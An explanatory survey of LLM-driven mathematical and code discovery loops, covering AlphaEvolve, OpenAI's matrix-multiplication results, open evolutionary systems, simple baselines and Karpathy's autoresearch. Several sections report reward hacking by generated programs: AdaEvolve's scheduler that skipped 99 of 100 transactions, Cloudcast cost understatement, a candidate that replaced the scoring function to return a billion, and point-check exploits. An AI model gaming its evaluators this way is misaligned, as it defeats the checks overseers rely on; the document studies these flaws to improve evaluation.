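At *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, which beats everything the laser method achieved. At *c* = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows. The algorithm is impractical because the constants hidden behind the exponent are enormous. OpenAI's original argument didn't construct an algorithm and covered only complex numbers. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a proof for every field, meaning every number system with the four usual operations. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that no combination of these ingredients can lower the bound further.

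On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no other ingredients can bring ω below 9/4 either, so ω is exactly 9/4. Until then the only known lower bound was 2, which follows from the answer having *n*² entries, and many years earlier it had been conjectured that ω was 2. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It concerns a different task, checking whether a list contains a repeated item, which a circuit can do by sorting the list and comparing neighbors. If ω were below 9/4, the resulting identities could be used to compress many such circuits into one smaller circuit. Repeating this enough times would give a circuit smaller than the minimum size that the proof establishes for the task, a contradiction.

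OpenAI formalized the exponent result in Lean, and the formal version covers algorithms that use division. The proof therefore rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed in a September preprint. OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size, *n*^(9/4)/2 rounded up, though Lean has not checked that part. For 4×4 matrices this bound is only 12, so it does not settle whether 48 multiplications is the minimum.

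The proof contained a second result that OpenAI did not announce. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the preprint. The result is that the minimum circuit size for detecting repeats grows faster than the length of the list. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only proportional to the length. Zamir thinks it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result's significance.

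OpenAI has published more about how it obtained the October results than about the November proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October results came from an unreleased internal model, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, mostly by one fixed procedure, and grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI told the model in the prompt to resolve each problem even if it was open. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint dated September 24 with a bound of 2.258 and the 9/4 preprint dated October 2, so the 9/4 bound may have taken more than one step.

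Kasanmascheff cites OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model had been working on the lower bound since the October release, about seven weeks earlier. OpenAI's October announcement does not describe an archive or a population of competing candidates, so it is unclear how closely either effort resembled a discovery loop.

AlphaEvolve could not have found the November proof on its own. An upper bound on ω needs one good algorithm, which an evaluator can score, but a lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues ran into the same limit throughout their study of 67 mathematical problems. Most of the problems involved finding upper and lower bounds on some quantity, and AlphaEvolve could often work on only one of the two.

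### Search mode and generalizer mode

The 67 problems came from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and included some that mathematicians had already solved. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

One problem is to find how evenly the sum of two random numbers can spread out. The two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2, and the aim is to choose the distribution that makes the peak probability density of their sum as low as possible. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. A simple formula that concentrates probability near one end gives π/2, about 1.571, which some mathematicians once thought was optimal. Before the study, numerical searches had lowered the peak to 1.50992, and the best proven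 lower bound was 1.28.

In its search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for good distributions. Programs that each print one distribution would be poor candidates here, because scoring is so quick that a conventional search has the advantage. Each candidate program receives the best distribution found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it, and is scored on the best distribution it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a search through millions of possibilities.

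In this mode, the loop passes on the best construction as well as code. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do better later. The final construction may come from several programs in succession, none of which could have produced it from scratch. Georgiev and colleagues found the evolved programs hard to interpret for this reason, but mathematicians can still study the construction itself. A construction for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture led Terence Tao, a member of the team, to write a separate paper.

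In generalizer mode, the program must handle every size of a problem, and the evaluator averages its performance over many sizes. This is meant to lead the model to recognize a pattern in good solutions for small cases and write it as a general rule. The best general rules came when the prompts included previous solutions only for small sizes. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the system having less need to look for a simple idea when it had more data.

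### Kakeya sets: a construction, a proof and a formal check

The clearest use of the generalizer mode is on Kakeya sets over finite fields. A Kakeya set is a set of points in a grid that contains a complete line in every direction. The grid's coordinates run from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime number, and lines wrap around at the edges. The problem is to make the set as small as possible. A 3×3 grid has four directions, and its smallest Kakeya set has 7 of the 9 points.

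Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many large primes at once, so that a trick for one prime would earn little. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and has

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, or 697 of the 2,197 in the grid when *p* = 13. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and an error of at most some multiple of *p*, so the improvement is slight.

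A good score on many primes doesn't prove that a construction works for every prime, so the team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning agent, which produced the formula for the number of points and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes, a check that would expose many errors in the reasoning. For one construction, they also used AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, to produce the complete Lean proof mentioned earlier.

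In four dimensions both of these checks failed. Deep Think's proof linked the construction to elliptic curves, on which the number of points varies irregularly from one prime to the next. The size of the set is

*p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16

plus an error that grows like *p* to the power 3/2. Without an exact formula, the team could not confirm the result by counting points for a few primes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. They did the same in five dimensions, where the error grows like *p* to the power 5/2. Both constructions again agree with the best earlier ones in their two largest terms and differ only in the smaller ones.

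The four-dimensional set also closely resembles the published construction. Outside one three-dimensional slice of the grid, the two are the same except for the variable names, and inside the slice they are fairly similar. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper, though its language models' training data may have included it. Georgiev and colleagues still think that finding the construction by ordinary trial and error would have taken a long time.

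### Nikodym sets and the effect of one hint

For a closely related object, the Nikodym set, every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is again to use as few points as possible. In two dimensions, over a field whose size *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of sets that leave out about *q*^(3/2) of the *q*² points.

Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that the better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that leave out a constant fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and later found several different constructions that match the known result. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raises the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to about a million, out of 104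 million.

The experiment shows that the system could do better than its first run, although nobody could have known this from the first run's score alone. On an unsolved problem, nobody knows which target is achievable, so the user may have to guess at an ambitious one. Failure to find a better construction is then weak evidence that none exists.

In three dimensions, the improvement came from people. AlphaEvolve proposed a set built from complicated surfaces, which was hard for Deep Think to analyze. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and added an argument based on random choices. Their construction improves on both AlphaEvolve's and the best earlier one, and it works in every dimension from three upward. Tao developed this result, too, in his own paper.

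### Computing power, models and expert advice

Georgiev and colleagues measured how computing power affected AlphaEvolve's performance on the problem of the sum of two random numbers. They ran it with between 2 and 20 parallel processor threads, averaging over 100 runs for the lowest thread counts and 10 for the highest. Runs with 20 threads beat the published bound much sooner but used more model calls. A user in no hurry can therefore save money by running fewer threads for longer.

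The comparison of language models used the same problem, with 50 runs on a cheap model and 20 on an expensive one. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. Even with about twice as many calls, the cheap model cost far less overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. This advantage doesn't carry over to hard problems. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

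AlphaEvolve also always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and one insightful piece of advice in the prompt almost always improved the result considerably. The system tends to develop the advice it receives without departing from it. Some of the knowledge behind a result may therefore have come from the prompt, which complicates any claim that the system works autonomously. Georgiev and colleagues credit the best results to the combination of human expertise and computation.

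### Cheating, failures and suitable problems

The team uses "cheating phenomenon" to mean evaluator exploitation. Exploitation was possible when the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points, as described earlier. For example, cos(20π*x*) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 and −1 halfway between them, so a test at those multiples would accept it as positive. Exploitation was also possible when the setup relied on the sometimes unreliable answers of an inexpensive language model. Some searches also settled on valid but trivial solutions, and the researchers had to redesign the evaluator to steer the search away from them.

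The choice of score affects how well AlphaEvolve searches, even when no candidate exploits a loophole in it. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the cylinders that touch gives the same score to an arrangement that almost works and one that is far from working. A score based on the distances between the cylinders distinguishes the two, and using it made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly on problems that have no smooth score of this kind.

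AlphaEvolve did best on large groups of related problems, such as packing problems with different numbers of objects. A search program that works for one size is often a good start for the next, so Georgiev and colleagues recommend evolving programs for related problems together. They consider the system well suited to finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They suggest that its failures could become useful for labelling some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard".

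The 2026 results on ω fit that judgment. AlphaEvolve improved the laser method's bound in the fifth decimal place, and two months later a different approach lowered the bound by 0.12. But that approach also came from a language model, so the limit that Georgiev and colleagues describe applies to this kind of search and not to AI in general.

Strong models can also produce record constructions when simply asked for them. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check, and asked each model to write a function that returns a solution. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results, though most of the models tested scored under 10%.

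### Ramsey and Zarankiewicz numbers

Georgiev and colleagues recommend targets that come as a long series of similar cases with exact checks, as graph problems do. The Ramsey number R(*s*, *t*) is the smallest number of people that guarantees either *s* who all know one another or *t* who are all strangers. R(3, 3) is 6. Five people who sit in a circle and know only their two neighbors include neither kind of trio, and this construction proves that R(3, 3) is greater than 5. For larger values of *s* and *t*, a better lower bound likewise requires a larger network that avoids both patterns.

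Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve in 2026 to raise the lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers, according to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026). Bhan and colleagues borrowed DeepMind's scoring method for their own search for bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers, which they ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

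The problem is to fill a grid of *m* rows and *n* columns with zeros and as many ones as possible, so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine crossings. The largest possible number of ones is called a Zarankiewicz number. As in search mode, the language model writes programs that construct grids rather than writing the grids directly.

Each program returns two grids. The first must obey the restriction, and its score is the number of ones it contains, doubled if that number equals the best so far and quadrupled if it is higher. The second may break the restriction and earns up to half a point, depending on how few forbidden patterns it contains compared with a random grid of the same density. Because scores are in the hundreds, the second grid mainly helps rank programs whose first grids are equally good.

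Bhan and colleagues ran at least 300 iterations on each of 51 grid sizes. They relied on cheaper models at first and used Claude Opus 4.6 more later, because the cheaper models could design a reasonable program but couldn't improve it enough to reach the upper bound. Each grid size cost $15 to $30.

For 44 of the sizes, mathematicians knew only an upper bound. OpenEvolve found grids that reach this bound for three of them, so the exact maximum is now known to be 116 ones for an 11×21 grid, 121 for 11×22 and 132 for 12×22. By the paper's formula, a random 11×21 grid with 116 ones would contain about 450 forbidden patterns, while the one OpenEvolve found contains none. The other 41 sizes now have explicit lower bounds, some of them one below the upper bound.

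The remaining seven sizes had known answers, so they serve as a test of the search. It found the right number for four and fell short for three. Bhan and colleagues suggest that many of their 41 lower bounds may already be optimal, but given those three misses, some can probably be raised.

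## Controlled tests of what the evolutionary part contributes

Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, so outside researchers have studied open systems with a similar design. The ablations in the AlphaEvolve white paper left open whether a much simpler procedure, given the same language model and budget, would find equally good programs. In the outside researchers' experiments, it did or came close on many benchmark problems. Starting from a good earlier program often helps, but there is much less evidence that archives, islands and elaborate rules for choosing parents help.

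### Five open systems

OpenEvolve is the closest of these systems to AlphaEvolve and has both islands and a MAP-Elites grid. According to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), it usually picks each parent from an archive of its highest-scoring programs, and occasionally from everything it has tried. ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve adapt as they run. According to *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ShinkaEvolve adjusts how it samples parents and rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones, while AdaEvolve adjusts its budget and how much it explores. EvoX evolves the rule for choosing parents alongside the programs.

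GEPA improves both prompts and programs, using a language model that learns from a few failed cases before it proposes a change. It picks parents from a Pareto front (Yang and Shi, 2026, *Lineage Is Memory*). A candidate is on the front unless another candidate does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A candidate with a poor average can therefore become a parent if it is the only one to solve a particular case.

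### What happens during a run

In May 2026, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues released EvoTrace with their paper *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. EvoTrace records the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The runs cover six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with five language models and 100 iterations per run.

In the median run, about 30% of the lines that candidates added were lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In one run, the model changed a constant in the search procedure from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The main text describes these lines as exact copies, but an appendix indicates that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers,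 and changes to comments or spacing. Restoring an old line can be sensible if the code around it has changed. However, the model often has no information showing that it is repeating an earlier edit, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it what its parent's lineage has deleted.

The median lineage from the starting program to a run's best program was 6 steps long in mathematics and 4 in the programming contests, though each run produced about 100 candidates. Most candidates therefore passed no code down to the best program. They were not all wasted, since any search has to try things that fail, and a program outside the lineage can still appear in a prompt as inspiration.

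Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether breakthroughs depended on luck. They took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each, sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The replies nearly always ran but almost never matched the original program, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, but this percentage compares total scores, not gains over the parent program. If a parent scored 90 and its child 100, a replay that scored 76 would be worse than the parent.

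The strongest result came from tuning constants, such as step sizes and the number of restarts. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and changed only their constants, using Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. With 24 evaluations per program, tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. The researchers also compared 15 of them with the best program that the full run eventually found, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

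This experiment suggests that the later iterations on mathematical problems mostly do work that a conventional method could do in 24 evaluations. It doesn't show that a tuner could replace the whole run, because evolution had produced the programs that went into the tuner. A language model labelled every change in the dataset, and the most common kind was adjusting constants, which fits the explanation that later iterations are mostly tuning. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. They brought in an outside software library, made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm. The model's labels matched a human's exactly on 74.5% of a 200-edit sample, but were unreliable for the library category.

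### Public and private scores

For the contest problems, the contest site, AtCoder, ranks entries on private test cases. These serve as a held-out test, since the search uses only a public score during a run. Pelleriti and colleagues scored each run's starting and final programs on the private cases for 30 combinations of system and problem. The private score rose in nine combinations, fell in nine despite a higher public score, and was unchanged in the other twelve.

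According to the paper's text, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but its table shows three: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). GEPA overfitted on 1 of 7. These counts are too small to rank the systems, and two systems can get opposite results on the same problem. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

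### Best-of-k and the number of seeds

Researchers usually run each system once or a few times per problem and report the best score. They call each independent run a seed, after the number that sets its random choices. A system's best-of-*k* score is the expected highest score among *k* randomly chosen seeds.

Suppose four seeds of system A score 6, 6, 7 and 7, and four seeds of system B score 2, 3, 4 and 10.

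| Seeds (*k*) | Best-of-*k* for A | Best-of-*k* for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 8.50 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 10.00 |

For *k* = 2 there are six possible pairs. Three of B's pairs include the 10, and the best scores in the other three are 3, 4 and 4, so the average best score is 41/6, or 6.83. In general, with the scores of *n* seeds sorted from lowest to highest, the *i*-th score is the best of a random *k* with probability C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and B for someone who can do three.

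In September 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, using the small model gpt-5-mini throughout. Each combination of system and task had 40 seeds of 200 iterations. The table shows two of the tasks. Cloudcast is a planner for sending data to several places at low cost. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

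| | Cloudcast, 1 seed | Cloudcast, 40 seeds | Heilbronn, 1 seed | Heilbronn, 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

The scores are multiplied by 1,000 for Cloudcast and by 100 for Heilbronn, and higher is better. EvoX comes last on Cloudcast with one seed and first with 40. The one-seed figures are averages over all 40 runs, so they are fairly stable. The 40-seed figures are less stable because each is the score of the single best program from all 40 runs. Another 40 seeds might put the systems in a different order.

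The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also varied by system. With a budget of about 800 candidates on PRISM, a scheduler for servers that run language models, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22 iterations. A comparison that gives both systems the same number of iterations per seed may therefore strongly favor one of them.

### The scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions

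AdaEvolve's best program seemed far better than the others at ordering database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. The evaluator gave each program three workloads of 100 transactions, measured the makespan (the total time the schedules took) and computed the score as 1,000,000/(1 + makespan). AdaEvolve's program scored 21,277, over four times any earlier result.

| System | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
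|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The evaluator checked only that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, so a schedule with a single transaction always passed. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same flaw less obviously, dropping about 45 transactions from one workload and completing the other two. EvoX's best program, which ranked last, was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

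Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds ended with the one-transaction trick. The chance that a random sample of *k* seeds includes at least one of them is

1 − (40 − *k*)(39 − *k*)/(40 × 39).

The chance of seeing the flaw is 5% with one seed, 15% with three, 44% with ten and 76% with twenty. A researcher who followed the usual practice of one to three runs would probably have missed it. Running more seeds raises the chance of finding a good program, but also of finding one that scores well because of a mistake in the evaluator, and picking the highest score then selects that program.

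The exploit probably distorted the one-seed comparison too. AdaEvolve had the highest average of the three systems over 40 seeds, at 4,766. But if both seeds that used the exploit scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below both EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229).

In October the same team published a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), in which they reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's best score had been 5.06 times what independent attempts by the same model achieved, but was 1.02 times as high after this check.

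The follow-up also found that an exploit can spread widely once it enters the archive. In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The Cloudcast evaluator had a different flaw. It calculated costs from network data that the candidate submitted, so a program could understate the cost of its plan. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked the submitted solutions directly, and the researchers found no exploits there.

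### Two baselines without selection

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler procedures. The first, independent sampling, prompts a model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches. The prompts for each new batch include a random selection of the previous batch's programs that ran without errors. Later programs can therefore build on earlier ones, but the procedure doesn't favor higher-scoring programs until it picks the final answer.

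The main test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results could change with another seed.

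Both baselines, independent sampling and sequential sampling, beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could generate 50 programs. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two.

In the fourth domain, each method designed a procedure that called a small model several times to answer mathematics contest questions. The model's answers varied between attempts, so a mediocre procedure could score well by luck, and the search would then choose it. The chosen procedures scored more than 10 percentage points lower on a later year's contest. They did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the top 20% of procedures with more repetitions let independent sampling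 choose a much better one.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the setup around a search matters more than the search procedure. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result on circle packing in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints about the problem, but in only one run with a minimal prompt. On another problem, an inequality in which lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large as the first.

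### Equal numbers of candidates, unequal costs

Most comparisons allow each method the same number of candidates, but an evolved candidate uses more tokens than an independent one (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write). Its prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. In their October follow-up, Oved and colleagues measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens for an evolved candidate and 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent one. The tokens used for one evolved candidate would be enough for almost six independent ones.

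With equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and slightly lower in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. Oved and colleagues think this is because a good Heilbronn program can be improved many times, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

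Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates made less difference than the paper's title suggests, and much less than removing the scheduler exploit. Evolution's average advantage fell from 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 combinations were already within 5% before the change.

The size of the advantage also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results to gpt-5-mini on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead was 30% on the three systems tasks and 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. The budgets favored sampling because the comparison had to stop when the pool of 8,000 independent attempts ran out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded runs and was still improving.

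A small percentage can matter a lot in mathematics. One task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's published result is 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's is 2.63598, so record attempts differ in the fourth decimal place. Evolution's lead over sampling on this task is 1% to 4%, which is hundreds of times larger than the difference between those two results. A stronger model narrows the gap. In the study by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632, still below both published results.

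### The case for the full method

The best evidence for the full method comes from people who build evolutionary systems. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, report tests that suggest the opposite of what Gideoni and colleagues found, though they don't respond to that work. They compared their system, CodeEvolve, with a version that had only basic evolution and one that sent the model the original prompt and program every time. The full system did better than both on average across nine problems. For packing 32 circles, it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve. For 26 circles, the basic version needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up with the full system.

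CodeEvolve also found better solutions than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, with the same model and evaluation budget. These comparisons use three runs per version. They also measure the budget in evaluations instead of tokens, which puts the version without evolution at a disadvantage. This disadvantage is smaller for basic evolution, whose prompts also build on earlier programs.

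Luo and colleagues report that adding structure can improve evolutionary systems. Their SeaEvo method stores a written description of each program's strategy, groups similar strategies and steers the model away from those that have stopped improving. Adding it to existing systems raised scores on four systems tasks by an average of 20.6%, again over three runs. Two of these tasks were PRISM and transaction scheduling, where Oved and colleagues later found that the evaluators could accept programs that skipped most of the work. SeaEvo's programs for those two tasks need to be checked for this before the gains can be attributed to better strategies.

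*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a test with more repetitions, in which each method had ten runs of 64 candidates. The candidates were programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. All three evolutionary versions kept improving throughout their runs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few candidates. This comparison also gave each method the same number of candidates, but prompting had almost stopped improving, so several times as many attempts might not have closed the gap.

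### Inheritance without an archive

Many of these disagreements come from comparing a complete evolutionary system with no evolution at all. A few experiments separate the effect of editing an earlier program from the effect of the rest of the system.

Yang and Shi ran 1,750 searches to measure the effect of building on the best candidate so far. They compared searches in which the model always edited that candidate with searches in which it always went back to the starting one. Both were limited to 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for code. Editing the best candidate raised accuracy on held-out cases by 0.238 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when the restarting version received a summary of all its failures in every round, it did worse than a version that edited the best candidate and saw only four failures.

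Most of the tasks required the model to discover hidden rules from its mistakes, such as the exact names of the categories it had to use. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this design favors methods that accumulate rules from one candidate to the next. Building on earlier candidates matters less in circle packing, where a model can write a complete optimizer in one attempt.

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested the simplest form of inheritance on harder mathematical problems. Their method keeps only one program, with no archive and nothing to encourage variety. In each round, the model proposes 64 or 512 edits to that program, and the best edited version replaces the program if it scores at least as well.

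On circle packing, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated edits to the original program, and its best run was also ahead on a problem about the overlap between two functions. On a third problem, about sets of integers, the methods did about equally well. Beck and colleagues then tried several additions on the overlap problem, such as keeping several top programs, adding varied ones and evolving separate populations. None gave a significant improvement, and most made the results worse.

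This result may not hold for other models and problems. Gupta and colleagues started from a similar procedure and added the parts of OpenEvolve one at a time, then did the same with TTT-Discover, a system that chooses parents with a tree search. They tested 30 procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, generating more than 3.1 million candidates. No procedure was reliably the best. Occasionally choosing a parent other than the leading candidate helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The versions closest to the full OpenEvolve generally ranked below simpler ones.

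They also found that a run's early progress predicts its final score. They therefore propose starting several procedures, stopping the weak ones early and giving their remaining budget to the others. This did better than committing to one randomly chosen procedure or running several to the end.

### What this means for AlphaEvolve

None of these experiments ran AlphaEvolve itself. The open systems copy its general design, but Google has published few details of its program database, so outsiders can't tell how closely they match. Most of the tests also used small or older models and short runs. AlphaEvolve's users may run thousands of candidates on programs with hundreds of lines. Building on earlier candidates may matter more in such searches than on problems where a model can write a good solution from scratch.

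Gideoni and colleagues think their results probably hold for larger budgets. They cite a later study in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment. This gives their view some support, but a proof checker gives a search much less guidance than a numerical score does, so different methods may work best for the two kinds of problem.

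Sequential sampling did worse than AlphaEvolve's published score on five of the nine problems. The largest gap was on how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found 593 and both baselines found 438. AlphaEvolve used a different search procedure, and it probably also had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. We can't tell from the published scores which of these differences mattered.

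Later methods also have an advantage when they compete with a published record. Beck and colleagues included AlphaEvolve's bound, 0.380923, as the number to beat in their prompt for the overlap problem, and Hill Sampling reached 0.380898. In the Nikodym sets experiment, AlphaEvolve improved greatly once its prompt mentioned that a better result was possible. A fair test would give AlphaEvolve and a simple loop the same models, prompts and token budget, and run each with many seeds.

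It is uncertain how much of the credit for AlphaEvolve's discoveries belongs to the evolutionary search, and how much to the language models, the evaluators and the people who set up the problems. The answer wouldn't affect whether the discoveries are valid, because anyone can check the 48-multiplication method, and Google measured the benefit of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule after deployment.

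## Autoresearch and loops without a fixed evolutionary procedure

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a discovery loop for improving the code that trains a small language model. An agent edits the code, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the model improves. The loop has no archive of programs, no islands and no rule for choosing parents.

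### One file, five minutes, one number

The agent may change anything in one file, train.py, including the network's design and the algorithm that adjusts its weights. After each run it reads the validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text outside its training data. Better predictions require fewer bits, so a lower score is better. If the score is the lowest so far, the agent uses the edited file as the starting point for the next edit. Otherwise it restores the old file. Later attempts start with one program and a record of past experiments.

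A second file, prepare.py, contains the evaluation, and the agent may not edit it. If it could, the easiest way to lower the number would be to change how the file computes it, for example by testing the model on simpler text. Making the file read-only may not be enough, because train.py imports code from prepare.py, and a program can replace imported functions while it runs. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, describe a signal-processing benchmark with this weakness. One candidate replaced the scoring code's correlation function with one that always returned a billion, and it scored 200 million. They now run candidates in one process and compute scores in another.

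The time limit also prevents the agent from improving its score just by training longer, which usually makes language models better. A larger network processes less text in five minutes, so it scores better only if it learns enough more from that text to compensate. Five-minute runs also allow about 12 experiments an hour. However, the best program for five minutes on one chip may not be the best for a longer run or a larger model.

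In Karpathy's best-known run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, about 3% of the total (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Karpathy then applied these changes together to a larger model, which made training 11% faster.

### Comparison with classical tuning methods

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for choosing model designs and settings automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments.

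In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 settings from train.py, such as the network's depth and several learning rates, and let classical methods tune them. One method, TPE, estimates which values tend to give good results. Another, CMA-ES, samples settings from a normal distribution, which it shifts and reshapes toward the better ones. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three seeds.

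| Method | What it could change | Average best result | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | 0.991 | – |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all of train.py | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
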